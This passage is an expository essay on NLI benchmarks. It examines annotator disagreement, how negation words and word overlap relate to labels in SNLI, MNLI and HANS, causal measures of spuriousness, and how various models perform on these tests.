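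In a further experiment, raters disagreed more when they were given more context. The average variance of their ratings was 0.34 for two single words, 0.41 for two sentences, and 0.56 for a paragraph and a sentence. For example, people mostly agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking", but after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, some treated the two as contradictory and a smaller group stayed neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call these results exploratory because longer texts are also harder for raters to work through.

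In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) studied 450 MNLI pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. A later project, ChaosNLI, had collected 100 new labels for each pair. Jiang and de Marneffe sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, and a pair could belong to several. The most common were inferences that are probable but not certain (165 pairs), the meaning of particular words (124) and coreference, or whether two expressions refer to the same thing (75).

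In one of the coreference pairs, the premise describes a building that Nur Jahan, the wife of Jahangir, had built for her father, "who served as Mughal Prime Minister." The hypothesis is "Nur Jahan's husband Jahangir served as Mughal Prime Minister." Of 100 annotators, 31 chose contradiction, which is right if both sentences refer to the same prime minister. Another 45 chose neutral, which is right if the two men could have held the office at different times. The other 24 chose entailment, perhaps because they overlooked the switch from father to husband.

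Suppose we change "served" to "did not serve". Annotators who assume a single prime minister should now choose entailment instead of contradiction, while those who allow for two should still choose neutral. The two groups disagree about whether the negation affects the label, and therefore about the causal graph. Their combined votes match neither group's view, and no single label for the edited pair would be correct for both.

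Other disagreements are about the world. In another pair, somebody remarks "It's absurd but I can't help it", and Sir James nods. Asked whether Sir James thinks it absurd, 63 annotators chose entailment, 35 neutral and two contradiction. They may all have understood the sentences the same way and agreed that a nod usually signals assent, but differed over how likely a conclusion must be before it counts as entailed. Jiang and de Marneffe point out that the same spread of votes can come from either kind of uncertainty. To separate the two, they suggest collecting explanations or letting annotators choose several labels.

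A few disagreements seem to come from annotators' habits. When a hypothesis reuses most of the premise's words, annotators tend to choose entailment even if the hypothesis does not strictly follow. Jiang and de Marneffe identified this in only eight pairs, but they suggest it may partly explain why high overlap is associated with entailment in MNLI. If they are right, overlap affects the label people record because they are inattentive, but it does not affect whether the hypothesis follows.

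Chen and colleagues checked 1,000 ChaosNLI pairs for unclear reference and found it in 47% of those from SNLI and 46% of those from MNLI. The ChaosNLI annotators were not explicitly told to assume reference determinacy, and their majority label was more often neutral when reference was unclear, as we would expect if some of them had stopped assuming it. This shift towards neutral is better evidence than Chen and colleagues' claim that annotators separate contradiction from neutral better when reference is clear, because their published correlations point the other way. In the SNLI sample, votes for the two labels correlate at −0.61 for unclear pairs and −0.23 for clear ones, and by their measure −1 would be perfect separation.

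### Did MNLI's annotators share a convention?

Williams and colleagues expected coreference to cause trouble in MNLI because a government report rarely describes a single visible scene, and they doubted that anyone could write coreference rules that untrained annotators would understand. But after they tried several prompts and discussed them with the annotators, agreement was almost the same as in SNLI. They concluded that the annotators had "agreed on a single task definition" and applied it across genres.

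This is a good reply to the worry that MNLI's labels are arbitrary. In the non-fiction prompt, the researchers asked writers for sentences "about the situation or event in the line" and invited them to use what they knew about the world. These instructions favoured reference determinacy and a typical reader's standard of inference. The annotators who checked the labels also had a reason to learn what the researchers wanted, because they could earn a dollar each time they matched the researchers' own label on a small set of pairs. A tester who edits an MNLI pair therefore has good reason to assume that both sentences refer to the same boat.

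The agreement figures, however, are weaker evidence than they look. If annotators shared one definition and each missed the gold label at random 11.3% of the time, the overall rate in MNLI, all five would agree on about 55% of pairs, close to the actual 58.2%. But a mixture of clear pairs and pairs with two defensible readings could produce a similar rate. Five labels per pair are too few to distinguish these explanations, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's larger samples suggest that a minority of pairs do have two readings.

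Agreement among one project's annotators also does not make their convention right for another project. SNLI's annotators unanimously labeled the race car and lonely road pair a contradiction, but a fact-checker would be wrong to use one sentence to refute the other. Before edited SNLI or MNLI pairs are used to predict how a model will behave in fact-checking, they should be relabeled without assuming that both sentences describe the same scene.

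## Is a negation word spurious evidence of contradiction?

Removing "not" from the hypothesis about the boat reversed the label when both sentences described the same boat. Labels in SNLI and MNLI mostly rely on the assumption that both sentences describe the same thing, so a negation word in these datasets can be real evidence about the label. But many workers also used a negation when they had to write a contradiction, which strengthens the association between negation and contradiction regardless of how "not" affects a particular sentence.

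### How strong is the association?

Gururangan and colleagues measured how closely each word goes with each label, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The numerator is the probability that an example has both the word and the label. The denominator is what that probability would be if the two were independent, so PMI is zero for a word unrelated to the label. They added 100 to the counts to favour words that discriminate strongly between labels. Negation words scored high for contradiction, but none of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in each dataset occurs in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions or 7.6% of MNLI's.

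Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted two-word phrases in SNLI's training data. The last two rows are phrases without a negation:

| Phrase | Occurrences in contradictions | Chance of contradiction, given the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| nobody is | 1,784 | 100% |
| nobody has | 340 | 100% |
| are no | 544 | 95% |
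| is no | 524 | 94% |
| no one | 733 | 93% |
| at home | 1,848 | 93% |
| is sleeping | 3,737 | 86% |

"At home" is as good a sign of contradiction as "no one", presumably because many captions describe people who are out. We therefore can't tell from the strength of an association whether it comes from the meaning of negation.

The association is weaker for negation in general than for these phrases. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, used an automatic detector and found a negation in 1.2% of SNLI's sentences and 22.6% of MNLI's, compared with 9% to 30% in several collections of ordinary English. Among development pairs that contain a negation, the most common label, almost certainly contradiction, accounts for 54.4% in SNLI and 50.2% in MNLI, whereas it would account for about a third if negation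 made no difference. These figures include negations in premises, which can't make any label more likely, so the association for hypotheses alone is probably stronger.

A poster by Gururangan and colleagues gives a clear example of the workers' habit of using negation to write contradictions. The premise describes an older man in a red cap painting the Golden Gate Bridge, and the worker contradicted it with "Nobody wears a cap." Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) observe in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* that outside annotation tasks, people often contradict each other without using a negation.

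### Necessity and sufficiency

To describe what a word does to a label, Joshi and colleagues borrow two quantities from the theory of causation, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS):

PN = P( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y )

PS = P( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y )

Xᵢ is the word in position i, and xᵢ is the particular word under study, such as "not". X₋ᵢ is the context, which is all the other words in the pair, and x₋ᵢ is the particular words that fill it. Y is the label, and y is a particular label, such as contradiction. Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) is the label the example would have if someone put xᵢ in position i. Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) is the label it would have if someone put a different word there, drawn at random from the words that fit. The bar again means "given".

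PN is therefore the probability that replacing the word would change the label, given an example that has both the word and the label. PS is the probability that inserting the word would produce the label, given an example that has neither.

The differential example shows how to calculate both. The premise is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow." Suppose six words could replace "not" and all are equally likely. The lists and labels here are invented for illustration.

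| Replacement | New hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| also | The differential will also grow | Entailment |
| certainly | The differential will certainly grow | Entailment |
| eventually | The differential will eventually grow | Entailment |
| slowly | The differential will slowly grow | Neutral |
| never | The differential will never grow | Contradiction |
| hardly | The differential will hardly grow | Contradiction |

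Four of the six replacements change the label, so PN is 4/6, or about 0.67. The other two are also negative words. If we were studying negation in general instead of the word "not", we would exclude them, and PN would be 1. PN also depends on how likely each replacement is. If "never" had half the total probability, PN for "not" could not exceed 0.5.

PS for this one context is 1. Whichever of the four non-contradictory hypotheses we start from, putting "not" in the gap gives "The differential will not grow", which contradicts the premise. PS becomes lower only when we average over other contexts, as in these invented insertions with the same premise:

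| Hypothesis without "not" | Label | Label after inserting "not" |
|---|---|---|
| The differential will grow | Entailment | Contradiction |
| The differential will add up to a lot | Entailment | Contradiction |
| The differential will surprise the bank | Neutral | Neutral |
| The differential will pay for a car | Neutral | Neutral |
| The differential will double by spring | Neutral | Neutral |

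Two of the five become contradictions, so the average PS is 0.4. Joshi and colleagues' general measures are averages of this kind. For PN, they average over the contexts in which the word and the label occur together:

PN(xᵢ, y) = ∫ PN(xᵢ, y | X₋ᵢ) p(X₋ᵢ | xᵢ, y) dX₋ᵢ

They define the average PS in a similar way.

### Estimates from real pairs

Joshi and colleagues give preliminary estimates of PN in an appendix, but they don't estimate PS. They applied their gap-filling edit to 20 random examples, using the language model RoBERTa-large, and labelled the results themselves. The estimated PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for lexical overlap and 0 for a punctuation mark that they had artificially tied to a label. If 0.8 means 16 out of 20, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.92, so the estimate for negation is rough but well above zero.

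Hossain and colleagues collected data that allow a separate check. They examined 100 pairs with negations from each of SNLI and MNLI and asked whether dropping the negation would change the label. It would for 76% of the contradictions in each dataset. This is close to 0.8, although they dropped negations instead of replacing them and included negations in premises.

Their data also give some idea of PS. They added "not" to the main verb of the hypothesis in 500 random pairs from each dataset and relabelled the results. Afterwards, 41.0% of the SNLI pairs and 47.6% of the MNLI pairs were contradictions. About a third must have been contradictions beforehand, and PS excludes those pairs. If adding "not" undid all of them, every contradiction afterwards was new and PS was about 0.62 for SNLI and 0.71 for MNLI. If it undid none, PS was only 0.12 and 0.21. PS is probably nearer the upper figures,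 because negating the main verb of a false sentence usually makes it true. If one in five of the original contradictions survived, for example, PS would be about 0.52 and 0.61.

Joshi and colleagues describe the PS of negation as low. It is well below 1, but on this evidence "about a half" would be more accurate.

### Why an ideal reader depends on "not"

Joshi and colleagues use PN and PS to separate two kinds of feature that researchers call spurious. The director's name in the Spielberg review has low PN and low PS, so a model should ignore it. Negation has high PN, so even an ideal reader has to use it.

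On this view, a model errs when it predicts the label from "not" alone and ignores the words that "not" combines with. Joshi and colleagues give two reasons why this might happen. The training data may contain "not" so often with one label that the model relies on it too much, or the model may never have learned how "not" interacts with other words, as in a double negation. Balancing the labels would address the first problem, but the second could remain.

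Even when average PN is high, negation may not matter in a particular contradiction. In Joshi and colleagues' counterexample, the premise is "The woman was happy" and the hypothesis is 'The woman angrily remarked "This will not work!"' The contradiction comes from "angrily", so it remains if "not" is removed, and PN in this context is close to zero.

A negation can also apply to only part of a sentence. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) gives the example "Not the first time that they pulled that off", where "not" applies to "the first time" and the speaker still means that they pulled it off. A model that applied "not" to the whole sentence would misinterpret it.

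Negation is unnecessary much more often in pairs with other labels. Hossain and colleagues found that removing it would leave the label unchanged in 93% of neutral SNLI pairs and 83% of neutral MNLI pairs. In one of their entailment examples, the premise is "A man with no shirt on is performing with a baton" and the hypothesis is "A man is doing things with a baton", which follows whether or not he is wearing a shirt. The claim that negation is necessary should therefore be limited to contradictions, and even there about one negation in four could be removed without changing the label.

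### Is spuriousness 1 − PS?

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature for a label as 1 − PS. They call a feature spurious if this number is above zero, meaning that adding the feature sometimes fails to produce the label. They admit that the definition may be too strict, because context can alter the effect of almost any feature. One of their examples of a sufficient feature is "the movie is brilliant", which tends to make a review positive. But a reviewer might write "My brother, who likes everything, insisted that the movie is brilliant." If such cases count, every feature in language is spurious, and we can't use the term to tell features apart.

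They deal with this by treating a feature as non-spurious in practice if its spuriousness is low, but they don't say how low. We can still use the scale to rank features. A meaningless punctuation mark has a spuriousness of 1, while the rough estimates above put negation nearer 0.5. But without a threshold, we can't use the scale to decide whether 0.5 counts as spurious.

The definition also fits poorly with their own argument. They say that a dependence on "not" that comes from its effect on the label is "not spurious per se", but the definition still classes "not" as spurious. This is because the definition uses only PS, whereas their reason for letting models use negation is its high PN. PS and PN together describe negation well, but the definition omits PN, which matters more here.

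There is a further problem, which a little logic brings out. Suppose "not" denies the whole hypothesis and we label pairs strictly. If the premise entails a hypothesis, it contradicts the negated version. If the premise leaves the hypothesis open, it leaves the negated version open too. Inserting "not" therefore produces a contradiction from every entailment and from no neutral pair, which gives

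PS = entailments / (entailments + neutral pairs)

where both counts refer to pairs without "not". If the two labels are equally common, PS is 0.5. If a dataset has no neutral pairs, PS is 1 and the spuriousness of "not" is zero.

But the rule "negation means contradiction" would still fail in that dataset on entailments such as "The shop is closed" and "The shop is not open". PS excludes this case because it covers only examples that are not yet contradictions, and "The shop is open" already contradicts "The shop is closed". So zero spuriousness does not guarantee that a model can safely rely on the word alone, and the value for "not" depends partly on how many neutral pairs the dataset's makers included.

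### Meaning and habit

Joshi and colleagues distinguish two ways a word can be associated with a label. In a type 1 dependence, something else links them, and the word has no effect on the label. For example, a search engine may return mostly positive reviews of famous films, which associates the title "Titanic" with positive sentiment. In a type 2 dependence, the word affects the label, as "not" does when it reverses the meaning of an adjective. They point out that a word can have both dependences, as "not" does in NLI, where its meaning affects the label and workers also tend to use it when writing contradictions.

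Without the habit, the meaning of "not" under strict logic does not guarantee an association with contradiction. Negating a whole hypothesis turns entailments into contradictions and contradictions into entailments. If the two are equally common and writers negate hypotheses at random, these changes cancel out, and the presence of "not" alone does not help predict the label.

Joshi and colleagues say that a feature with high PN will not be independent of the label even without confounding, but one of their experiments shows that it can be. They built sequences of symbols whose label depends on whether the first two symbols match, and reversed that label whenever the symbol 2 was present. Removing the 2 always changes the label, so the 2 is necessary in each example that contains it. Yet in one version of the data, the presence of the 2 is statistically independent of the label.

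Real annotators do not follow strict logic, so it helps to look at what happens when somebody adds negation without regard to the label. Hossain and colleagues did this with their 500 random pairs per dataset, and the workers' habit cannot explain the results:

| Share of pairs that are contradictions | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All original pairs | about 33% | about 33% |
| Pairs with "not" added to a random hypothesis | 41.0% | 47.6% |
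| Original development pairs with a negation (commonest label) | 54.4% | 50.2% |

The first increase, from a third to 41% or 48%, comes from the effect of negation on the labels annotators assign. One possible reason for this effect is that workers wrote neutral hypotheses that were plausible given the premise, so denying them may have sounded false. The second increase roughly measures the habit. It is probably an underestimate because the last row includes negations in premises, and the rows also differ in where the negation appears and who chose the label. Still, the comparison suggests that meaning and habit both contribute, and that habit matters more in SNLI than in MNLI.

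Gururangan and colleagues note that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would create a new artifact, because the word would then appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses. The Hebrew benchmark's makers stopped using verb negation to create contradictions, which removes that habit but also some of the examples that would show whether a model understands negation.

A better approach is to keep the negated hypothesis and change the premise. Román Jaimes had a language model make small edits to premises so that entailments became contradictions and vice versa. For example, "Nobody wears a cap" would follow from a caption about bareheaded painters. In the resulting test set, the most suspicious phrases occur with contradiction exactly half the time. The negation word keeps its meaning, and a model needs the premise to predict the label. But every pair with "nobody is" in the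 hypothesis was originally a contradiction, and its edited version is an entailment, so the phrase now perfectly predicts that a pair is not neutral. Removing the association completely would also require neutral pairs containing the phrase.

Changing how people write the hypotheses can also help. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, lay people wrote one part and experts wrote another under a different protocol. The three words most closely tied to contradiction are all negations in the lay part, but only one of the three is in the expert part. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) builds hypotheses from questions and their right or wrong answers, so nobody has to invent a false sentence, and negation words no longer mark the pairs without entailment.

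These methods can have side effects. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) tested methods that start from pairs of similar sentences, and found a weaker link between negation and contradiction. But the link may have weakened only because the paired sentences shared so many words, and high word overlap is itself a suspect cue.

So the association between negation words and the contradiction label can be removed from the data without losing the meaning of negation, provided that negated sentences stay in it with a suitable mix of labels. This does not establish how training on such data affects a model.

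### When we can write the graph down

The causal role of a negation is hard to specify for sentences in general, but in one part of NLI, logic determines the causal graph. "I have some brown sugar" entails "I have some sugar", because brown sugar is a kind of sugar. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "I do not have any sugar" entails "I do not have any brown sugar."

A context such as "I have some …" is upward monotone, meaning that a true sentence stays true when we replace the word in the blank with a broader one. "I do not have any …" is downward monotone, so the sentence stays true with a narrower word. Whether a context contains a negation word doesn't settle which kind it is. "All … study English" is downward monotone without one, and "You can't live without …" is upward monotone because its two negative words cancel out.

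Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, studied pairs in which premise and hypothesis share a context and differ in one word or phrase. The label then depends on only two things:

| | Premise has the narrower word | Premise has the broader word |
|---|---|---|
| Upward context | Entailment | No entailment |
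| Downward context | No entailment | Entailment |

In their causal graph, the context affects the label only through its monotonicity, and the pair of words affects it only through which word is broader. A rule assigns the labels, so the graph doesn't need to model annotators' habits, but using the rule assumes that strict logic determines entailment. The "no entailment" label combines neutral pairs and contradictions, so the experiment tests whether models understand what negation does but doesn't measure negation's link to contradiction.

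As with the symbol 2, knowing that a context is downward doesn't help us predict the label if all four cells are equally common, but changing the context to upward always reverses the label.

Rozanova and colleagues also drew a graph for a model's predictions. It adds arrows for routes that a good model would not use, such as one from the wording of the context straight to the prediction. They sampled 400 pairs as starting points for each kind of change and searched their dataset for pairs that differed in one respect:

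| What changes | Should the prediction change? | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context, including its monotonicity | Yes | 14,270 |
| Context, but not its monotonicity | No | 20,910 |
| Words, including which is broader | Yes | 22,640 |
| Words, but not which is broader | No | 25,960 |

For example, replacing "He has no interest in …" with "I don't want to argue about this in front of …" keeps the context downward. With the words "seafood" and "oysters", both versions are entailments. The measured effect is the share of comparisons in which the model's prediction changes. This share should be 1 in the rows marked "yes" and 0 in the others.

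The results below are for models trained on SNLI, MNLI or both. Some were trained further on HELP, a small dataset designed to teach monotonicity. The study uses words to rank the effects of context. A model has high "sensitivity" if it changes its prediction when it should, and high "robustness" if it keeps its prediction when it should.

| Model | Word changes: prediction changes when it should | Word changes: prediction changes when it should not | Context: sensitivity | Context: robustness |
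|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SNLI | 0.350 | 0.341 | Mid | Mid |
| BART-large, MNLI | 0.618 | 0.342 | Low | High |
| BART-large, MNLI and HELP | 0.766 | 0.268 | Highest | Mid/high |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI | 0.613 | 0.343 | Lowest | Highest |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI and HELP | 0.754 | 0.276 | Highest | High |
| InfoBERT, SNLI, MNLI and Adversarial NLI | 0.674 | 0.291 | Low | High |

RoBERTa-large trained on MNLI responded to many of the changes to words but hardly to changes of context. It changed its prediction no more often when a new context reversed the label than when it didn't. A test that checked only whether predictions stayed the same when the context changed in irrelevant ways would rank this model among the best, because the model hardly responded to context changes of any kind. The model also scored 94% on MNLI with the labels reduced to two, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal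 the problem either.

Rozanova and colleagues conclude that such models assume upward contexts and ignore negation markers. In an earlier version of the study, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (2023), Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas suspect that the models predict entailment whenever the premise has the narrower word, whatever the context. They did not measure this effect separately.

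The measure records whether a prediction changed, not whether it was right, so a model that gave the wrong answer before and after every label-reversing change would get a perfect score for sensitivity. The comparisons also replace the whole context, so they show the effect of monotonicity rather than the effect of the word "not" alone. Neither weakness undermines the main finding about RoBERTa-large, because a model that rarely changes its prediction when the label changes cannot be following the label.

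This fault is the opposite of relying too much on negation, but a model can have both faults. It may have learned that "nobody" goes with contradiction without learning how a negation combines with the rest of a sentence. Hossain and colleagues found that a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI was right on 88.0% of the original development pairs with negation, but on only 66.7% of the pairs they made by adding negation to the premise, the hypothesis or both.

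Much newer models still sometimes ignore negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested recent language models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated the answer to the positive question, here "Madrid", in 37% to 71% of cases. Yoon and colleagues found that the models suppress this answer instead of using it to work out what to exclude, so the models repeat it when the suppression is too weak.

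## Is word overlap spurious evidence of entailment?

The counterfactual test is much harder to apply to lexical overlap than to negation. A tester can delete "not" from a hypothesis without changing the other words, but can't remove overlap this way because it is a relation between two texts and every word of the hypothesis counts towards it.

### The HANS test set

Much of the case against overlap rests on HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set that McCoy and colleagues built to find out whether models use three simple rules, or heuristics. Each rule predicts entailment for a certain kind of hypothesis:

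| Heuristic | Predicts entailment if the hypothesis is… | Pair where it works | Pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." / "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." / "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The senator near the lawyer danced." / "The lawyer danced." |
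| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted." / "The judges shouted." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." / "The actor slept." |

McCoy and colleagues expected training on MNLI to encourage these rules. In MNLI's training data, they found 2,158 entailments whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and just 261 such pairs with another label. A model may learn little about word order even from those 261. In 133 of them, only the premise contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could label these correctly by learning a rule about negation instead.

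For each heuristic, HANS has five templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it doesn't. Each template generates 1,000 pairs, for 30,000 in total. The nouns and verbs make sense in either order, so a model can't reject a hypothesis as implausible. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, but suggests that the actor did not.

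These were the original results, in percent, for four models trained on MNLI:

| Model | MNLI | HANS entailments | Non-entailments: lexical overlap | Non-entailments: subsequence | Non-entailments: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM (reads the words in sequence) | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
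| BERT-base (pretrained on a large body of text) | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Guessing would score about 50% on HANS. All four models did far worse than that wherever the heuristics fail.

People find HANS hard too. Three linguists averaged 97%, but Mechanical Turk workers averaged only 76%, compared with 92% for the same population on MNLI. The workers were probably not relying on overlap, because they did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%). McCoy and colleagues had excluded 105 of 200 workers for missing at least one of ten easy control questions, but this is unlikely to explain the similar scores. The controls either repeated the premise or negated it, and someone who relied on overlap alone would probably have passed.

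### Scores since 2019

Retraining the same model can change its HANS score greatly while barely changing its MNLI score. For BERT-base, *UNMASK* reports 9.5% ± 9.8 on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs and 84.6% ± 0.2 on MNLI.

Larger language models can answer from a prompt without special training on MNLI. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o this way, and *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) tested three open-weight models. None of the prompts included worked examples.

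| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.3 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 65.5 |

All of these models are more than a year old, and much stronger ones now exist, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

A single HANS score also doesn't show which way a model errs. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy separately for each label. On lexical-overlap pairs, Mistral-7B got 96.2% of the non-entailments right but only 53.9% of the entailments, so it erred toward non-entailment. Llama 2 70B erred toward entailment, and did so more strongly when its prompt included three examples from MNLI, with its accuracy on non-entailments falling from 40.7% to 3.6%.

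A higher score on HANS doesn't necessarily mean better understanding, either. When Min and colleagues added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. They found that the diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences, which made the model predict non-entailment more often.

Sun and colleagues also built a harder test in which high overlap appears alongside four other cues for entailment. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 63.4%. But a third of the pairs have debatable labels. In these pairs, the premise describes what somebody with a unisex name and a mostly male job did, and the hypothesis states that "he" might have done it. Sun and colleagues label them neutral because the person could be a woman. Someone who assumes that both sentences describe the same person, as MNLI's annotators were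 encouraged to do, would choose entailment for all of these pairs and could score at most 67% on the test. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that overlap misleads these models.

Embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search, provide better evidence. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested whether these models place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. The models performed poorly when only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom, had changed.

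### Replacing the doctor and the actor

Joshi and colleagues apply the word intervention to overlap using the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor." They replace one word of the hypothesis at a time. The table lists their four replacements, then three other edits. The overlap figures count every occurrence of a repeated word.

| Hypothesis | Overlap | Label |
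|---|---|---|
| The actor paid the doctor (original) | 100% | Entailment |
| The teacher paid the doctor | 80% | Neutral |
| The actor liked the doctor | 80% | Neutral |
| The actor paid the guard | 80% | Neutral |
| An actor paid the doctor | 80% | Entailment |
| The actor paid the doctor and true is true | 56% | Entailment |
| A performer gave the doctor money | 33% | Entailment |
| The doctor paid the actor | 100% | Non-entailment |

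Three of the four replacements end the entailment. The fourth keeps it because "an actor" means nearly the same as "the actor" here. Joshi and colleagues reason that a random replacement is unlikely to be a synonym, and conclude that overlap has a high PN for entailment. Their estimate of 0.7 comes from only 20 examples, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.48 to 0.85.

In the table, however, all four replacements lower the overlap by the same amount and only three change the label, so the change must depend on which word goes in. Adding "and true is true", a trick McCoy and colleagues credit to an earlier test by Naik and others, lowers the overlap much further but doesn't change the label, while swapping the two nouns ends the entailment with the overlap unchanged.

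We can also try the intervention on a pair with no overlap. "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", and the two sentences share no words. If we replace "outside" with "asleep", the entailment ends but the overlap stays at zero. For most content words in an entailed hypothesis, replacing the word would end the entailment, whether or not it occurs in the premise. A PN of 0.7 therefore shows that the words of the hypothesis matter, but not that their overlap with the premise does.

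The difficulty lies in the definition of PN, which holds all the other words fixed while one feature changes. For "not", the other words are the rest of the pair. Overlap depends on every word of the hypothesis, so it has no separate context to hold fixed. Similarly, nobody can change the difference in height between two people without changing the height of at least one of them. With P for the premise, H for the hypothesis and R for whether they concern the same things, as before,

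overlap = o(P, H) and label = g(P, H, R).

The two texts determine both the overlap and the label, and the overlap has no direct effect on the label. "Setting" the overlap to 80% means choosing one of the many hypotheses with that overlap, so PN depends on how we choose. PN is close to 0 if we sample only synonyms and close to 1 if we sample unrelated nouns. Joshi and colleagues' language model chooses words that fit the sentence, which gives a PN between these values.

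PN for "not" also depended on the choice of replacements, but there we could exclude "never" because it is another negation and so doesn't remove the cue. We have no such reason to exclude synonyms here, because replacing "the" with "an" does remove a shared word.

Joshi and colleagues are still right about what to expect from a model. Replacing "doctor" with "guard" changes the correct answer, so a tester shouldn't demand that the prediction stay the same.

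### When shared words are good evidence

Overlap and entailment go together for a sound reason, since restating part of a text usually preserves its truth. If angry tourists helped the lawyer, then tourists helped the lawyer. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, 89% of MNLI's training pairs with complete overlap are entailments, compared with about a third of all pairs. The share is 95% for pairs that fit the constituent heuristic. If all we know is that a hypothesis reuses the premise's words, it is reasonable to guess entailment.

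The exact percentage depends on what the workers chose to write. They could have rearranged almost any premise into a hypothesis that doesn't follow from it, but few did. Annotators may also have chosen entailment too readily when the wording was familiar, as Jiang and de Marneffe suspect. Neither habit explains the whole association between overlap and entailment, because a simple statement stays true when an adjective is dropped, whoever labels it.

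However, overlap never settles the label by itself, except in extreme cases such as a hypothesis that repeats the whole premise in the same order. The label also depends on word order, which determines who paid whom, and on what a clause is embedded in. "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" entails "The judges shouted", but "The lawyer said that the judges shouted" does not, even though both premises contain every word of the hypothesis.

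Word overlap is useful evidence of entailment only to a reader or model that has not fully understood both sentences. It is a reasonable fallback, but the order and structure of the words should take precedence over it. Negation is different, because a reader needs "not" to work out what a sentence means.

### Low overlap as a cue for non-entailment

If high word overlap suggests entailment, low overlap suggests its absence. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) examined whether models also rely on low overlap. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, tested them on SNLI and grouped the pairs by overlap, counting both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. The figures are percentages of correct predictions.

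| Overlap | BERT: entailment | BERT: non-entailment | RoBERTa: entailment | RoBERTa: non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Above 0% but under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
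| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

Both models miss more entailments as overlap falls. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias and note that it affects a wider range of pairs than the familiar bias, which appears only when overlap is complete.

We would expect this pattern if the models use low overlap as a cue, but differences in difficulty could also produce much of it. A model has to recognise several paraphrases to see that "Youthful Human beings are gathered around a flat surface to play a card game" follows from a caption about young people playing poker at a table. It is much easier to see that a woman sitting in a tree is not making her husband breakfast. A model that ignored overlap might still do worse on the first kind of pair than on the second.

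Sun and colleagues found weaker signs of both biases in GPT-5.1. They gave it MNLI pairs with high overlap (above 80%) and low overlap (below 20%), with the three labels equally common in each group:

| Pairs | Predicted entailment | Predicted neutral | Predicted contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap | 43.1% | 21.4% | 35.4% |
| Low overlap | 31.6% | 37.2% | 31.2% |

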